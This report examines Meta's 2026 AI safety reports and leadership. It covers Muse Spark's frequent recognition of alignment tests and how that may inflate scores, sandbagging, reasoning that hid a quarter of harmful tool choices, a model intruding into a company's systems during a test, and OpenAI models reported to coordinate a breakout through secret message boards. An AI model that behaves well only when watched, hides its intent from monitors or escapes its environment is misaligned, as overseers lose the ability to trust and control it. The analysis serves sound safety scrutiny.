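Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an "alignment test", sometimes mentioned Apollo by name, and concluded that it should behave well because it was undergoing a safety evaluation. This gave Meta reason to doubt that the model behaves in tests roughly as it will in use, which all of the results above assume.

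A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test could earn good scores and then behave worse with real users, so those scores would be little evidence of how it normally behaves. In the opposite problem, called sandbagging, a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide a dangerous ability.

Meta then used another language model to search Muse Spark's reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested. It found them in an average of 17.6 percent of samples on public tests and 1.0 percent on Meta's internal tests. Muse Spark may have read about the public tests during training, or the internal tests may look more like real requests.

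Meta then compared the samples in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it did not. It reported a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations:

- **AbstentionBench**, which includes questions that nobody could answer from the information given. The model correctly declined to answer in 82 percent of suspicious samples and 57 percent of the others.
- **CharXiv Missing Images**, which asks about charts that are not there. The model invented an answer in 14 percent of suspicious samples and 32 percent of the others.
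- **IHEval**, which tests whether a model follows the right instruction when instructions conflict. The scores were 0.87 and 0.82.

The model did better in all three when it suspected it was being tested. This fits the worry that overall scores overstate its performance, though Meta rightly cautions that something else could explain the pattern. For example, an obvious trick question may be both easier to recognise as a test and easier to answer correctly.

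"Three of twenty" is also less reassuring than it sounds. The twenty include evaluations in which Meta found no awareness, and Meta compared only ten in detail. Some of those ten had too few suspicious samples to reveal much. The test of sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users when it should push back, had three suspicious samples out of 1,319.

A deeper problem is that the method counts only suspicion that the model writes down, and another test in the same report gives reason to worry about that. PropensityBench offers a model safe and dangerous tools that work equally well, then puts it under pressure, such as a tight deadline. Muse Spark chose harmful actions 24.5 percent of the time, and its stated plans matched its actions in only 55 percent of cases. Someone who monitored only its reasoning would have missed a quarter of the bad behaviour. Scale AI built the test with academic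 researchers and ran it, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Because Meta has a stake in Scale, the test was not fully independent.

Meta concluded that the model's awareness of being tested had not affected the launch decision, because the model showed almost no sign of it in the tests of dangerous capabilities. This is the best argument in the report for trusting the chemical and biological rating, but it helps much less with alignment, where the model noticed tests most often. Meta conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

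In June Meta released Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that has several copies of the model work on a hard problem together. Meta gave it the same risk ratings and again postponed the full assessment of new biological weapons.

### Muse Spark 1.1: the July report

Muse Spark 1.1 came out on 9 July 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and this time the safety report carried the same date. It was also a riskier kind of release, because outside developers could now build the model into their own software and give it tools. Agent tests that had been hypothetical in April therefore applied to real products.

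The two reports sometimes give different scores for the original Muse Spark. On StrongREJECT v2, a test of attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, the original's failure rate is 44.6 percent in the April report and 25.2 percent in the July one. The figures below come from the July report, where Meta calls the original model Muse Spark 1.0.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
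| Cybench: hacking puzzles solved at the first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| GDM Situational Awareness: the model's grasp of its own circumstances | 29.3% | 55.1% |
| Agentic Misalignment: harmful actions | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| StrongREJECT v2: successful attacks on restrictions | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo: successful prompt injections | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| MASK: honesty under pressure | 89.1% | 95.7% |

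The first row helps explain why Meta could no longer rule out that the model, without safeguards, had reached the "high" level for cyberattacks. The model solved most of the short puzzles but succeeded in only 0.5 percent of attempts at CyScenarioBench, a set of harder attack scenarios, compared with 26.0 percent for GPT-5.5. Given this mixed evidence, treating the model as high-risk was the cautious choice. Meta again rated every risk moderate or lower with safeguards in place.

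In August 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 got into a real company's systems during a safety test by the contractor Irregular. The Next Web describes the event as a hack.

The fall in Agentic Misalignment from 47.7 to 1.1 percent is the most striking improvement in the report. Meta had written in April that it was training its models to cooperate with people when goals conflict, and the large gains on other safety tests suggest that this and similar work helped. But some of the fall could come from the new model recognising the test. Agentic Misalignment is a published test of the sort that the first Muse Spark often recognised, and the new model understands its own circumstances much better. Testing it on new, unpublished scenarios of the same kind would help to separate the two explanations.

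### Muse Wonder

Muse Wonder came out in October 2026 with a model card, ahead of its full safety report. According to Pogorelec's summary of the card, Meta could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but with them it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in all three areas. Pogorelec doesn't mention a similar doubt about cyberattacks, so it is unclear whether Meta's concern about Muse Spark 1.1 carried over to the stronger model.

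Meta called Muse Wonder "our most aligned model to date". The full report matters for judging that claim, particularly on privacy. Meta designed the model to remember details about its users across conversations and bring them up when relevant. In April, the first Muse Spark did badly on a test of this skill. Over repeated tasks, it revealed 78.3 percent of a fictional user's personal details at least once where they did not belong, compared with 5.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Meta says it trained Muse Wonder not to share private information without permission. It also advises developers to have a person confirm any irreversible action. The deleted emails show that an instruction in the conversation can disappear, so software should enforce that confirmation.

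### Whose name is on the reports

Each of the 2026 safety reports credits teams and names one or two people for correspondence.

| Subject of the report | Date | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 28 April 2026 | Summer Yue |
| Code World Model | 7 May 2026 | Summer Yue |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 3 June 2026 | Nathaniel Li and Summer Yue |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | Nathaniel Li |

The second entry, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), covers an open-weight model for writing and reasoning about code. The assessment followed the 2025 framework and found no additional risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem". Meta mostly dropped this generous comparison with existing AI from the 2026 framework.

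Li was first author on WMDP (2024), a set of questions about knowledge useful for making weapons. Meta uses WMDP in the Muse reports, none of which lists a job title for Li.

The change of contact author from Yue to Li may have been a handover, but nothing in the reports shows that Yue had left Meta or changed posts by July, or that Li had become head of any team. A contact author only answers correspondence about a document, and the July report concerned an update to an existing model, so Yue could have delegated it and kept the same job. Most likely, Yue was the senior figure in alignment at MSL in the first half of 2026, judging by Yue's title as well as the reports, and Li had a leading part in the safety evaluations by the summer.

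Meta's next long public account of safety, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), appeared in September and explained how Meta protects Muse, its consumer agent. Its author was Tarek Sheasha, a software engineer and vice-president at MSL, rather than Yue, Li or another known leader of the alignment team.

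## The Virtue AI team's short stay and the public position of Meta's leaders

Meta also hired safety leaders from outside. On 25 June 2026 Axios, citing an internal post, reported that Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo were joining MSL with other members of Virtue AI, the startup they had founded. (Bo Li is not the Nathaniel Li of the Muse reports.) Virtue AI's security tools helped businesses automate red teaming, block unsafe behaviour in running AI systems and govern their use of AI. Meta hired the team without buying the company, and did not disclose the terms. It had done the same in March with the team behind Dreamer, a startup that helps people build agents.

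Song, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, became vice-president of AI research, according to *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* (Chow, 2026). The job title doesn't mention safety, but Song wrote on X that the job was to help shape Meta's safety and security efforts. Meta gave a similar reason for the hires in an internal memo, writing that as it shipped AI products to billions of people and built more capable agents, "keeping those systems safe, reliable, and trustworthy is foundational".

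On 2 October, 99 days after the Axios report, Meta confirmed that it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI, as Gold reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (2026). Spokesman Andy Stone attributed the decision to clashing work styles. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," he said, adding that MSL remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk. "Work styles" could refer to many things, including office habits or a dispute over how long to test a product before launch. There is no known public reply from Li, Song or Koyejo.

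Meta launched the Muse agent in early September, while the team was there. The team specialised in securing agents, so it may well have worked on Muse, but no source describes its work at Meta. MSL had also made abrupt cuts before, laying off more than 600 people from three of its four AI teams in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025).

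### What the reporting lines show

According to Axios, Li and Song would report to Nat Friedman, and Koyejo would report to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, led MSL alongside Wang, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Cuts 600 Jobs in AI Division to Streamline Operations*. Under Meta's framework, the Director of Alignment and Risk reports to Wang. So on paper, people responsible for safety at MSL reported to at least three different bosses in the summer of 2026.

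The rest is inference. The memo's emphasis on products and agents suggests that Li and Song were there to secure what Meta shipped, while Koyejo's place at FAIR points to longer-term research. The division can't have been very neat, because Song had a research title and reported to Friedman. No source connects any of the three founders with Yue's alignment team, and none names a head of safety below Wang with authority over all of this work. If no one held that role, any disagreement between the groups over whether a product was safe enough would have had to go to the top of MSL.

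### Zuckerberg: safety through a balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out the new organisation's aims in a letter that MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) dates to 30 July 2025. He wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence", an AI more capable than any human that would help its user pursue their own goals. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg wants to give everyone their own personal superintelligence* reports that he contrasted this with the rest of the industry's focus on automating work. The letter also warned of "novel safety concerns" and said that Meta, which had built its reputation in AI on open Llama models, would have to be careful about what it released as open source.

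Zuckerberg made the full argument a year later in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026. He argues that because people want incompatible things, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', and no technical work could make it benevolent to everyone. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people and institutions have superintelligence and keep one another in check. He argues, for example, that someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but that the courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He reasons the same way about hacking, expecting widely available AI to help defenders fix every system.

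The essay also redefines alignment to mean that Meta's agents should share the goals of the person using them, within legal and safety limits. Zuckerberg says most labs use alignment to enforce a central set of values, and gives the example of a model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg's approach turns safety into a question of who has power and leaves open whether anyone can control the systems. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The column cites OpenAI models that used secret message boards to coordinate a breakout from their test environment. It also criticizes Zuckerberg for never explaining how his approach would deal with an irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic, and for making policy proposals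 that suit Meta's business.

The objection has merit on control, because agents can check one another on people's behalf only if they do what those people want. Zuckerberg answers that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so alignment will have been solved by the time billions of people are using and scrutinising them. But wide use mostly shows that agents behave well where their users can see them. Apollo found that Muse Spark often recognised safety tests, which is a reason to doubt that good behaviour under scrutiny is enough to show that agents are aligned.

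The pandemic example is also awkward for Zuckerberg, because an AI that finds a software flaw can help fix it the same day, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested, made and distributed. He proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments, and says labs should keep reducing the biological risks of their models. He also writes that harmful uses of this kind have been rare, and that if examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta's framework is more cautious, since it requires the company to look for such dangers before a release.

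Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment." He called on governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

In the essay's most concrete promise, Zuckerberg writes that Meta "is implementing" a structure in which its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. He says neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed. The April framework gives the board only general oversight of compliance, and no known version of it includes the new power. Zuckerberg doesn't say whether the review comes before a release or whether the board could stop one. He also acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company, which limits how far its directors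 can defy him.

Zuckerberg is less guarded about open releases in the essay than in the 2025 letter. He says open source improves safety by preventing a few companies from controlling AI, and that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon". He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

### Who should set the pace

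Two weeks before the essay, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It argues that the world may need the option to slow down and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to do so alone, but it doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

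On 28 July, 62 of the 1,134 signers were Meta employees, compared with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day. The Meta signers included Shengjia Zhao, the company's chief scientist, who wrote that society might not be ready for the speed of AI progress and that this would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks".

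Song also signed the statement and is the clearest case of a Meta safety leader who did. In a comment on it, Song cited two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as evidence that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Nearly a quarter of the signers on 28 July were anonymous, so people whose names aren't on the list may still have signed.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, but Zuckerberg declined to join them. On 15 September he wrote that "every lab has the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace and can take its own steps to do so, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). His reasons were that companies face "significant liability" for harm and that customers won't want agents that fail to do what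 they ask, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026). As proof, he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security without calling on anyone else to do the same. He was still making this argument later that month, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

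The delay is evidence that a company can hold back a product on its own. It is weaker evidence that a company would hold back its research, for reasons Zuckerberg gives in his own essay. He writes that any lab that doesn't let its AI spend substantial computing power on improving itself "will inherently fall behind", and that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. The employees describe this pressure in their statement. Customers are also a poor safeguard against harm to third parties, since an agent that helped its user break into someone else's network would be doing what the user asked.

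Meta let the Virtue AI team go 17 days after Zuckerberg's post. Despite the timing, there is no evidence that Song's signature had something to do with it. Meta's chief scientist had signed too, and the company parted with the team it had hired from Virtue AI, not just one signer.

Meta also did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November 2026. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported. The declaration set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so signing would have committed Meta to little. Meta has given no known reason for not signing, and Google did not sign either, so Meta's absence is weak evidence of its position, though it is consistent with Zuckerberg's preference for leaving each company to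 act on its own.

### Wang: "Superintelligence is Arriving"

Wang took a darker view than Zuckerberg in a post on X on 22 November 2026, titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". Two days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. Wang saw the proof as a sign that models would soon be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, quotes him as writing that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

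Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without limits, or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field, as Giella reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026). But he called it "lazy thinking" for the industry to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He urged companies to prioritise safety, alignment and security, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026).

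The post drew more than eight million views in half a day. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, responded that elected officials should do everything possible to stop the labs from handing control to machines. Wang replied that he was warning against that path and that it was not inevitable. He said Meta was investing more in safety every day, and pointed to the delay of Muse and to Zuckerberg's call for labs to spend most of their computing power on serving people rather than self-improvement. He wrote this seven weeks after Meta confirmed the end of the Virtue AI arrangement.

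Wang and Zuckerberg both want AI to give individuals more power, and want most computing power to go to people's own purposes. They differ over what happens when AI starts to improve itself. Zuckerberg writes that letting an AI system direct its own goals "is not inherently harmful by itself" as long as the balance of power favours people. If Wang is right that people could not control an AI a thousand times more capable than they are, giving each person such an AI would not produce the balance Zuckerberg expects.

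The policy that Wang cites in Meta's defence doesn't remove this difficulty, because it limits the share of computing power that goes to self-improvement but doesn't limit what the system becomes able to do with that share. Zuckerberg's essay describes how a self-improving system might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence out of the same hardware. Running on a fraction of the world's computers, it could then outmatch everyone else combined. Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while still devoting the large majority of it to people.

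Neither Lichtenberg nor Giella reports that Wang called for a pause or backed the coordinated slowdown Zuckerberg had rejected. His warning is still unusually significant because, under Meta's framework, he is the executive who approves the company's releases.
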